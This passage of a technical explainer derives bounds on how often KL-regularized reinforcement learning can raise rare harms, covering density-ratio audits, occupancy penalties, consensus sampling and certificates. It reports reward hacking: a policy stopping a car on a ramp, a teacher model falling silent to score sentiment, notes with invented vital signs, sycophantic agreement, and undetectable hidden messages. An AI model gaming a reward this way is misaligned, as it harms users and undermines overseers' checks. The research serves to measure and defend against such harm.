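The same density ratio also helps determine the minimum number of samples a developer needs to find the optimum. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, a learner that gets its responses by sampling from the model needs a number of samples at least on the order of the largest density ratio or exp(R/β), whichever is smaller.

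### An agent that retries

Suppose a service has crashed, and an agent can either restart it or give up. A restart works half the time, and a tenth failed restart corrupts the database. The base policy restarts with probability 1/2 at each step. The score is 1 if the service ends up running and 0 otherwise, and the temperature is 1. Under the base policy, each step has a 1/4 chance of being a failed restart, so the probability of corruption is 4⁻¹⁰, or 0.95 in a million.

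The optimal policy follows from working backwards. Let v(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s plus the average value of the next state. The value of the state itself, and the optimal action probabilities, are

$$v(s)=\beta\ln\sum_a P(a\,|\,s)\,e^{v(s,a)/\beta},\qquad Q^*(a\,|\,s)=P(a\,|\,s)\,e^{(v(s,a)-v(s))/\beta}.$$

After nine failures, a restart is worth 0.5 and giving up is worth 0, so the optimal policy restarts 62% of the time. At the first step, a restart is worth 0.71 because a failure still leaves more chances, so the policy restarts 67% of the time. Over ten steps, the increases in restart probability multiply to a factor of 16.7. The harm rate is 16 in a million, which exceeds the 2.6 in a million given by exp(Λ) × p.

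Corrupting the database gets the lowest possible score, so the objective doesn't reward the harm. A tilt over complete runs would have made corruption rarer, at 0.6 in a million. But no policy can achieve that tilt, because it would require the first restart to succeed 63% of the time, and no policy can raise the real chance of success above one half.

An identity from Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows where the extra factor comes from. Taking logarithms of the optimal action probabilities and adding them up along a run x gives

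$$\beta\ln\frac{Q^*(x)}{P(x)}=R(x)+\sum_t\xi_t-v(s_0).$$

R(x) is the total reward, v(s₀) is the value of the starting state, and ξₜ is a surprise, meaning the average value of the next state minus the value of the state the agent actually reached. A surprise is positive when the outcome is worse than expected. For plain text, all surprises are zero, which gives the earlier bound. In the restart example, the surprises from the ten failures add up to 3.233. Subtracting the starting value of 0.415 leaves 2.818, the logarithm of 16.7.

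Selection can therefore favour runs in which the agent keeps taking a reasonable gamble and losing. An evaluator who looks only for harms that score well would miss these runs.

The operator can avoid the problem if the agent works in a sandbox and nothing takes effect until the operator accepts the finished run. The operator can then discard whole runs, including their unlucky outcomes. Rejection sampling over complete runs produces the exact tilt, and the bound of exp(Λ) × p applies to the accepted runs. This doesn't work for actions that take effect immediately, such as sending an email.

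### The KL limit still holds

When outcomes are random and the total reward has a bounded range, the optimal policy is still within Λ²/8 nats of the base, as it is for a single choice.

By the gap identity, which Liu proves for random environments, the base policy's optimality gap is β KL(P‖Q*). The gap is also the optimal policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty, minus the base's expected reward. Equating the two gives

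$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\|P)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[R]-\mathbb{E}_P[R]}{\beta}-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q^*).$$

Let τ be the total variation distance between Q* and P. The first term on the right is at most Λτ, and by Pinsker's inequality the second divergence is at least 2τ². The difference Λτ − 2τ² is at most Λ²/8.

With Λ equal to 1 and a base harm rate of one in a million, the harm rate of the exact optimum is therefore at most 1.45% in any environment. The restart example shows that it can be at least 16 in a million. A developer who wants to claim a harm rate near the lower figure has to know something about the environment.

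### When the number of steps is random

The total reward may have no upper limit, for instance if an agent earns up to 1 at each step and can run for any number of steps. Liu studies runs that end with probability 1/L after each step, so they last L steps on average. This is equivalent to the usual practice of discounting later rewards.

A random length is enough to make the density ratio unbounded. In Liu's example there is one state and two actions, which earn 1 and 0, and the base chooses each half the time. The next state is always the same, so the optimal policy picks the rewarded action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)) at every step. A run that takes this action N times and never takes the other has a density ratio of

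$$\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-1/\beta}}\right)^N.$$

With L = 10 and β = 10, the ratio exceeds exp(L/β), or 2.72, after 21 steps and reaches 131 after 100 steps. Runs that long are rare but possible.

Multiplying the largest possible increase at each step gives a very loose bound. The probability of a single action can rise by a factor of up to exp(L/β), so a run of L steps could gain a factor of exp(L²/β). Liu's theorem avoids this. For every event H that can happen during a run,

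$$P(H)\ge e^{-2.75L/\beta}\,Q^*(H)^{1+6L/\beta}.$$

Liu's aim was to show that data collected by the base policy cover what the optimal policy does, so the theorem limits how small P(H) can be. Solving for Q*(H) turns it into a harm bound:

$$Q^*(H)\le\left(e^{2.75L/\beta}\,p\right)^{1/(1+6L/\beta)}.$$

This bound holds for any environment, base policy and temperature, provided the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The table evaluates it for a base harm rate of one in a million. The second column gives the bound for an environment with no randomness and exactly L steps. The last column uses only the KL divergence of the optimal policy. This divergence is at most L/β nats because the optimal policy's expected total reward is at most L and the base policy's is at least 0.

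| L/β | No randomness, fixed length | Liu's theorem | KL limit of L/β nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.21 | 0.095 |
| 1/6 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.019 |
| 1/60 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |

The theorem's bound is looser than the KL bound when L/β = 1, but about 670 times tighter when L/β = 1/60, where it is close to the bound for an environment without randomness.

Liu's proof also works with other pairs of constants. Replacing 6 and 2.75 with 5 and 4.43 lowers the bound to 0.8 in a thousand at L/β = 1/6 and to 3.1 in a million at L/β = 1/60.

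These temperatures are very high compared with those in published training runs. For an agent that takes 50 steps on average and can earn a reward of up to 1 at each step, L/β = 1/60 means a temperature of 3,000. Many agents get only a single score at the end. If that score lies between 0 and 1 and the temperature is 1, L/β is 50 and Liu's theorem gives no useful bound, but the limit of Λ²/8 nats still gives a bound of 1.45%.

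### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts from the identity for the log density ratio. The starting value v(s₀) is never negative, so dropping it bounds the log ratio from above by the total reward plus the sum of the surprises. Both terms can be large, but Liu shows that they rarely are.

The total reward is at most the number of steps, N. Since N has a geometric distribution with mean L, the average of exp(cN/L) is at most 1/(1 − c) for any c between 0 and 1.

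Each surprise has mean zero given everything that happened before it, so their running sum is a martingale, the mathematical model of winnings in a fair game. Liu proves that the expected variance still to come is at most 2L² from any point in the run. Using only the fact that a single surprise can be as large as L would give a total variance of about L³ over L steps. The bound is smaller because the value they change always stays between 0 and L, so large surprises can't keep happening. A standard argument then extends this bound on the expected variance to the higher moments, and so to the exponential of the sum.

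Together these steps limit a moment of the density ratio u = Q*/P:

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}\!\left[u^{\beta/(6L)}\right]\le0.457.$$

In other words, the Rényi divergence of order 1 + β/(6L) is at most 2.75 L/β. Hölder's inequality then gives the harm bound, as it did for Gaussian scores.

Liu also computed this moment exactly for 900 randomly generated decision problems with two to eight states. Its logarithm never exceeded 8% of the proved limit. Random problems seldom contain the long sequences of unfavorable outcomes that make the ratio large, so the result is better evidence about typical environments than about the worst one.

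### Why a fixed factor is impossible

In Liu's theorem, the base harm rate p is raised to a power below 1, so the worst case it allows grows relative to p as the harm becomes rarer. Liu uses a chain of states much like the restart example to show that no proof can bound the harm by a fixed multiple of p. At each state, the action "go" has base probability one half. Half the time, "go" leads to the most valuable state, and otherwise it leads to the next state in the chain. The action "quit" earns nothing.

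Each additional state in the chain lowers the base policy's chance of reaching the end by a constant factor and raises the density ratio by a constant factor, so no single constant works for chains of every length. With 20 restarts instead of 10, the base harm rate is 0.9 in a trillion, and the optimal policy multiplies it by about 310.

For temperatures of at least L, Liu proves that on these chains

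$$P(\text{end})\le Q^*(\text{end})^{1+\kappa L/\beta},$$

where κ is at least 0.045 and rises to about 0.135 for large L. The theorem has 6 in place of κ, so the two results are far apart. The restart example corresponds to L/β = 1 with a very large L. Its base harm rate equals the optimal harm rate to the power 1.26, while the theorem allows a power of 7.

Some of this gap comes from the method of proof. The constant 6 could be lowered, but the method needs it to stay above 4.79. No refinement of the method could reach 2, because the exponential moment of the run length would become infinite. Liu leaves open whether a sharper theorem or a worse environment would close the rest of the gap.

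A fixed factor does exist if the agent can reach only a few states. Let S be the number of reachable states, and measure harm by the share of discounted time that the agent spends on harmful state–action pairs. Liu proves that this share can grow by a factor of at most

$$e^{(2S-1)L/\beta}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the time spent in each state is a ratio of sums, in which every term is a product of S − 1 transition probabilities. The optimal policy can raise or lower each probability by a factor of at most exp(L/β), so the ratio changes by a factor of at most exp(2(S − 1)L/β). The choice of action in the final state adds another factor of up to exp(L/β).

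For a base harm rate of one in a million and L/β = 1/60, this cap is tighter than the theorem's bound of 3.7 in a million if there are at most 39 states. At L/β = 1, it is tighter only if there are at most six states. The cap could be useful for a simple controller, such as a lift's, but a language agent's state includes its whole conversation, so there are far too many states for the cap to be useful.

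### Penalizing actions or visited states

All these results assume a penalty that adds up the KL divergence between action probabilities over the whole run. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for comparing policies by the states they visit instead.

One of their test cases simulates cars merging onto a highway from an on-ramp. The true goal is a short commute for everyone, and the objective is the average speed of all cars. Under typical human driving, the two are correlated. A policy trained only on average speed learns to stop its car on the ramp permanently, which keeps the highway traffic fast but means the drivers behind the stopped car never arrive. Braking briefly is ordinary driving, so no single action looks unusual, but the base policy would almost never keep a car on the ramp indefinitely.

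Small changes in action probabilities can add up over a run. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps on average and starts in a good state. Under the base policy, it moves to a bad state with probability 1% per step and never returns. A new policy raises this probability to 2%. The average time in the bad state rises from 50 steps to 66, but the divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.004 nats per step. If runs are 100 times longer and the probabilities 100 times smaller, the share of time in the bad state changes by the same amount, but the divergence per step falls to 0.00004 nats.

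Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no penalty based on the average divergence per step can guarantee an improvement over the base policy. The result holds for a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and for any increasing function of the average.

Adding up the divergence over the run, as Liu does, avoids this failure. The sum is the KL divergence between complete runs, and it is never smaller than the divergence between the distributions of visited states. In the example it is about 0.13 nats for both run lengths. But the sum also grows when the policy changes actions that don't affect where it ends up, such as which of two equally good lanes a car uses, so a limit strict enough to prevent harm may leave little room for useful changes.

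For plain text, a KL penalty is the same whether it compares action probabilities or visited states. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the summed divergence between action probabilities equals the divergence between visited states if the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Both conditions hold when the state is the text so far, but few other environments satisfy them.

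Their proposed penalty is the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. An occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, with later steps discounted. Let φ be the correlation between the objective and the true reward under the base policy. If both gains are in units of standard deviations under the base, then

$$\text{true gain}\ge\frac1\varphi\left(\text{objective gain}-\sqrt{(1-\varphi^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

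For example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, a gain of 0.4 in the objective guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. A weaker correlation φ requires a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the penalty's weight as the objective's standard deviation times √(1 − φ²).

This guarantee covers average reward, but the same divergence also limits how often rare harm occurs. The earlier chi-squared bound on the harm rate applies, with χ² in place of 2ρ and p as the share of time the base policy spends in harmful states. If p is one in a million and χ² is 0.1, the new policy spends at most 317 millionths of its time in harmful states. The bound depends only on the two policies' distributions of visited states, so it holds however random the environment is.

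An earlier version of the experiments used KL divergence for both kinds of penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands (higher is better), for the traffic task and an insulin task. In the insulin task, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the objective includes only the cost of treatment.

| Training | Traffic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
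| No penalty | −57.4 | −599 |
| Action penalty, best weight | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| State–action occupancy penalty, best weight | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| Action penalty, weight chosen without the true reward | −55.1 | −460 |
| State–action occupancy penalty, weight chosen without the true reward | −1.25 | −182 |

With the best weight, the action penalty works nearly as well on traffic but does not improve on the base policy on blood glucose. Finding that weight requires the true reward, which a developer usually doesn't have. The last two rows instead use the weight at which the divergence drops most sharply. Under this rule, the action penalty fails on both tasks, and the occupancy penalty works on traffic but leaves the simulated patient much worse off than the base policy would.

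The latest version adds chi-squared penalties and an RLHF task. It reports that occupancy penalties led to better true reward in every environment, and that chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the choice of weight.

In practice there are too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network to predict which of the two policies visited a given state. This estimate can guide training, but it can't certify a harm rate of one in a million, because the second network's training data may not include the harmful states.

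## Checking the base harm rate and the density ratio from samples

Most of the guarantees above multiply the base harm rate by an upper bound on the density ratio, so anyone who gives such a guarantee needs evidence for both numbers. Samples can provide much of that evidence, but not for harms that nobody can recognise.

### Estimating the base harm rate

Suppose a developer draws n outputs from the base and finds no harm in any of them. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So n harmless samples give 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Establishing a limit of one in a million at that confidence takes about three million harmless samples.

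A base whose true rate is exactly one in a million would pass this test only one time in 20. It would need a true rate of one in ten million to pass about three times in four. If one sample is harmful, the limit rises to 4.7/n, and with two, it rises to 6.3/n.

The limit applies to the average over the test prompts. Showing that it holds for each of 1,000 prompts separately would take three billion samples.

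At this scale, automatic classifiers have to do most of the checking, and they miss some harmful outputs. If they catch a share s of these outputs, the limit becomes 3/(sn), so missing half of them doubles the limit. Developers can estimate s by mixing known harmful examples into the samples, but classifiers may catch those more easily than harms nobody has thought of.

### Harms that inspection cannot find

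For some harms, s is practically zero. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the examples of a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image and a vulnerability planted in a long program. Cryptographers have proved that even a superintelligent inspector could not detect some harms of this kind from the output alone. Three million samples that look clean provide no evidence about these harms, so a guarantee that covers them has to rest on trust in the base.

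Consensus sampling spreads that trust over several models. The developer has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't need to know which. In each round, the system picks a model at random and draws an output from it. The system accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it abstains.

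In each round, the chance of returning a given output is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which is at most its average probability under the safe models. Summing over the outputs in H and over the R rounds shows that the harm rate is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models. With ten rounds and three safe models out of five, each with a harm rate of one in a million, the limit is 10 in a million. If the system draws from the exact tilt of this distribution with Λ = 1, counting abstention as an output, the limit is 27 in a million.

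The method sometimes abstains, and how often depends on how much the models agree. If each round has a 30% chance of success, ten rounds all fail 2.8% of the time, but with a 1% chance, they all fail 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The method gives no protection if all the models share a fault.

### A base that imitates trusted people

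People often trust a base policy because it learned from humans who would never cause the harm. Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this is weak support for a KL limit.

Let D be the behaviour of the trusted people. Training the base P to imitate them makes KL(D‖P) small, and the KL penalty keeps KL(Q‖P) small for the policy Q. Together these do not limit KL(Q‖D), because KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Suppose the base matches the people except that, once in a million times, it takes an action they never take. Then KL(D‖P) is about a millionth of a nat. If Q is identical to P, KL(Q‖P) is zero but KL(Q‖D) is infinite. A policy within 0.125 nats of the base can take the action 1.45% of the time.

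A Bayesian imitator always assigns some probability to such actions. It averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the people, weighted by how well each has fitted their behaviour. In the simplest case, it starts by treating every rate of taking an action, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. If the people then decline the action n times in a row, it gives the action a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next occasion. This probability is about one in a million after a million refusals, and it never reaches zero.

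The imitator has even less relevant data in an unfamiliar situation. The main theorem in the paper concerns an ideal imitator whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs, with the prior weight halving for each extra bit of length. When an event happens for the first time in the system's history, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible value of the objective from then on, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the system's lifetime is small. The divergence in bits is at most the length of a program that specifies the event, the objective and the target value, plus a constant.

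The proof pairs each program that describes the people with a modified version. The modified program behaves identically until the new event occurs and then maximizes the objective. If the modification takes 20 extra bits, the modified program's prior weight is 2⁻²⁰ of the original's, about one in a million. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so no past data can change this ratio. The imitator therefore gives the switch to maximization a probability of at least about one in a million, and a policy that always switches has a KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats from the imitator.

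More training data hardly helps. It makes simple first-time events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can copy the base until that event, adding no KL divergence, and then diverge by the full amount the bound allows.

The theorem is much less of a problem for a bound on the density ratio. For a single choice among complete outputs with Λ = 1, the probability of a switch can rise only from one in a million to 2.7 in a million. However, this limit is a multiple of the imitator's harm rate, not of the people's rate of zero, and earlier samples can't measure the imitator's rate in a situation that has never occurred. The ideal imitator is also uncomputable, so the theorem's relevance to actual language models is an empirical question.

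### The silent teacher

To test this, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an older open language model, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained a policy to write the teacher's lines, with the unmodified model as its base. The unmodified model also wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the policy's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation. They designed the policy network to hold the total divergence from the base to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

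With a KL bound of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and short turns leave room for more replies. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. Most of its divergence from the base policy came in the first few turns, since more silence is likely under the base policy after several silences. With a bound of 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction with less success.

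GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It rated the base policy's conversation better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

Under a KL limit of 10 nats, a policy can always show any behaviour that the base model shows in at least 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that teachers keep answering with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. If they are right, the policy is further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, but they did not count such conversations in the training data.

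Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total KL limit fixed halved the divergence per token. Yet silence stayed about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with a limit of 20. A developer who reports only KL divergence per token would therefore miss the problem.

A silent teacher is a mild failure. The experiment supports the claim that selection favours simple behaviours to which an imitator gives too much probability. It doesn't test whether the highest-scoring behaviours are simple in general, which the theorem also requires.

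### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator (the trusted person) and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

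A model is in the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as likely, itself included. If the true model has prior weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so an action the demonstrator never takes gets zero. Every policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the demonstrator.

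The density-ratio bound improves in the same way. If the system stops instead of asking, the probability that it produces any given complete response is at most the probability that the demonstrator does. An exact tilt of this base, with stopping as one of the outputs, has a harm rate of at most exp(Λ) times the demonstrator's.

The cost is the number of requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum over all time, so requests become rare. The limit on that sum is

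$$A\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where A is the number of actions. In a toy example, the imitator chooses restaurants for the clients of a travel agency, with about half a million candidate models and α set to 10⁻¹⁴. With equal prior weights, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

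Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. The theory assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidate models, and choosing α requires an estimate of w. An ensemble of networks could be used in place of the plausible set. But where catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible model.

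### Auditing the density ratio

A developer can check the density ratio without knowing how training produced the policy. An earlier inequality bounded a policy's harm rate by splitting H at a threshold on the log ratio to the exact tilt. The same argument works with the base in place of the tilt, so for any threshold m,

$$Q(H)\le e^{m}\,p+Q\!\left(\ln\frac{Q}{P}>m\right).$$

The bound does not depend on the temperature or the range of scores, and it does not assume that training reached an optimum. To estimate the second term, the developer draws n outputs from the trained policy and computes the probability of each under both models. If the ratio of these probabilities exceeds the threshold for none of the outputs, the term is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The table uses m = 1 and assumes a base harm rate of one in a million.

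| Samples from the trained policy, none above the threshold | Limit on the second term | Limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 in a million | 1,003 in a million |
| 300,000 | 10 in a million | 12.7 in a million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 3.7 in a million |
| 30 million | 0.1 in a million | 2.8 in a million |

The developer may also set m to the highest log ratio in the sample, and the limit of 3/n still holds. In the earlier example with Gaussian scores and σ = 0.5, the highest log ratio in three million samples would typically be about 2.65. The resulting limit is about 15 in a million, compared with an exact worst case of 10.5 in a million.

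Even a small audit can reveal the worst cases that the weaker guarantees allow. For example, an optimality gap of 0.01 allows a policy that causes harm in 0.18% of its answers. Those answers have a log ratio of about 7.5, and a sample of 3,000 answers would contain about five of them. The auditor would notice them by their high log ratio, even without knowing that they were harmful.

The audit also works for agents in random environments. The environment responds with the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel in the density ratio, and the log ratio of a run is the sum of the log ratios of the agent's own actions. For the agent that kept restarting a crashed service, the largest density ratio was 16.7. With m set to ln 16.7, the second term of the bound is zero and the bound equals the exact harm rate of 16 in a million.

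If the checkers can recognise the harm, testing the trained policy directly is simpler. Three million clean answers show that its harm rate is below one in a million, without reference to the base. The audit is more useful for harms that nobody can recognise or that nobody has defined yet. The audit's second term doesn't depend on H, so the same audit works for every harm event, and a developer who later thinks of a new harm needs only the base rate of that harm. In the hidden-message example of Kalai and colleagues, the image looks normal, but the model that hid the message gives it a much higher probability than other models do. An audit could therefore catch such behaviour if training introduced it, but not if the base already had it.

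### Near access-freeness

Research on copyright uses the same bounds. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model that had no access to a particular work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every work and every prompt, its divergence from the safe model for that work is at most k bits.

They consider two measures of divergence. If k limits the largest log ratio, any event is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model. If k limits only the KL divergence, they add the condition that the log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its mean, except with probability δ. The bound on the probability of an event E is then

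$$Q(E)\le2^{(1+\varepsilon)k}\,P(E)+\delta,$$

where P is the safe model. This is the audit bound with m equal to (1 + ε)k bits. The worst policy within 0.125 nats of the base doesn't satisfy the condition for any useful ε and δ, because 1.45% of its answers have a log ratio about 77 times the mean.

Vyas and colleagues also give a filter, similar to the rejection step described earlier for trained policies, that resamples whenever the log ratio to any safe model exceeds k bits. They tested it by adding many copies of two images to a standard dataset of small images. The log ratios of the trained model's outputs formed two separate groups, and the higher group consisted exactly of the copied images. A threshold of 500 bits removed 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images that passed the filter was a copy.

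A limit of 500 bits can be meaningful for copyright, because a model without access to a work is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. Vyas and colleagues estimate that probability at roughly 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰ for one of these images. But if a harm has a base rate of one in a million, a limit of only 20 bits already allows it to happen every time. When Vyas and colleagues combined two language models of 350 million parameters, they found an average limit of 0.228 bits per token, which adds up to 20 bits in about 87 tokens.

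*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. One proof concerns a method that trains two models on separate halves of the data and samples in proportion to the lower of their two probabilities. This usually removes works that only one model has memorised, but it can fail if one model always returns a certain work when a prompt describes the work's ideas. The lower probability is then above zero only for that work, so after the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the method always outputs it. The definition of near access-freeness permits this because k can differ between prompts, and it is very large for this one.

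A harm filter can avoid the problem by refusing to answer when the log ratio exceeds m, instead of drawing again. Refusing does not rescale the probabilities of the remaining answers, so the harm rate is at most exp(m) × p on every prompt. This removes the second term of the audit bound, but the filter must run both models on every answer and withhold some answers.

Cohen's other proof applies even when k is fixed and very small. Each answer can reveal up to k bits of the training data, so a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it. The same applies to any harm that someone can assemble from several answers. If the log ratio can be as high as 1 for each answer, a particular series of 14 answers can become 1.2 million times as likely. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings. Neither proof affects the bound for a single answer to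 a given prompt.

### Choosing which outputs to label

At low temperatures, the density ratio may have no useful bound, and in that case safety depends on the objective scoring harmful outputs correctly. Developers often check a judge by having experts label a sample of outputs, then correct the judge before training against it. If the sample comes from the base policy, it will contain few of the rare outputs that the judge overrates, which training will favour.

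Dandapanthula and colleagues quantify this in the toy model described at the start, with K equally likely bad outputs. Each label corrects the judge only on the labelled output. If the bad outputs have total probability ε under the base, finding them all by sampling from it takes on the order of (K/ε) ln K labels. No method can succeed with fewer than about K ln K labels, and their method, envelope sampling, needs about that many.

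If there are 100 bad outputs with a total probability of one in a million, about 1,500 labels are enough for envelope sampling to succeed with 95% probability. Sampling from the base instead would leave about half of the bad outputs uncorrected even after 71 million labels. The theorem assumes strong selection, which requires a temperature below 0.072 if the judge scores bad outputs one point above the good one. In the running example, exp(Λ) × p also passes 1 at that temperature.

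The envelope of an output is the highest probability it could have under any tilt whose objective is close to the current judge. Envelope sampling draws outputs in proportion to this value, which minimizes the largest possible density ratio between a future trained policy and the sampling distribution. In practice, the developer first trains a model against the uncorrected judge, then samples from that model and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs.

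In the first of two experiments, a four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model labelled eight notes in place of a physician, and another rewrote the judge's instructions using the labels. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

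| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with base samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The second experiment used trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong belief. The base agreed with the user 3.1% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the exact tilt for a judge that rewards agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33% with base samples but had fallen to 2.1% with envelope samples. Collecting all 116 possible labels took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base.

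These faults occurred in 1% to 3% of base outputs, so the experiments don't show how the method performs on one-in-a-million harms. The method also requires labellers who recognise the harm, and it assumes that the judge is not too far from the truth, which developers usually can't verify. The labelled outputs deliberately overrepresent rare answers, so their harm rate is not an estimate of p.

### A complete certificate

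In the running example, a developer can now certify the trained policy without assuming it is an exact tilt. Two tests, each at 97.5% confidence, give 95% confidence overall, and each test requires about 3.7 million clean samples.

1. The developer draws 3.7 million answers from the base, using prompts typical of real use, and the checkers find no harm. The base harm rate is then at most one in a million.
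2. The developer draws 3.7 million answers from the trained policy, using fresh prompts of the same kind, and none has a log ratio above 1. The second term is then also at most one in a million.
3. The audit bound gives a harm rate of at most 2.72 + 1, or 3.72 in a million. A system that answers a million queries a day would produce fewer than four harmful outputs a day on average.

If the policy were the exact tilt at temperature 1 and scores lay between 0 and 1, no log ratio could exceed 1. A single log ratio above 1 would show that training missed the optimum or that the recorded probabilities are wrong.

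The same samples can be used to check those probabilities. The average of P/Q over answers from the trained policy should be 1, provided that the policy can produce every answer the base can. With 3.7 million samples and log ratios between −1 and 1, the average should be within about 0.001 of 1. This check would reveal a consistent error of 0.001 nats per token in one direction, because it would change the ratio for a 1,000-token answer by a factor of e.

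| Assumption | Consequence if it is false | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The checkers recognise the harm | The true base rate is higher than the limit | They miss known harmful examples mixed into the samples |
| The base is safe with respect to harms nobody can recognise | The certificate does not cover those harms | Not in the samples; an independently built model might give the suspicious outputs much lower probabilities |
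| Test prompts resemble real ones | Both terms may be larger in use | Log ratios above 1 become more common in use, or users report harm; a rare trigger prompt may show neither |
| The recorded probabilities match the samplers in use | The threshold of 1 has no clear meaning | The average of P/Q differs from 1 |
| The samples are independent | The confidence is lower than stated | Repeated prompts, random seeds or answers |
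| Neither the model nor its sampling settings have changed | The certificate describes a different system | Log ratios change on a stored set of answers |
| The harm occurs within one answer | The limits multiply across answers | The log ratios of one user's answers add up to well over 1 |
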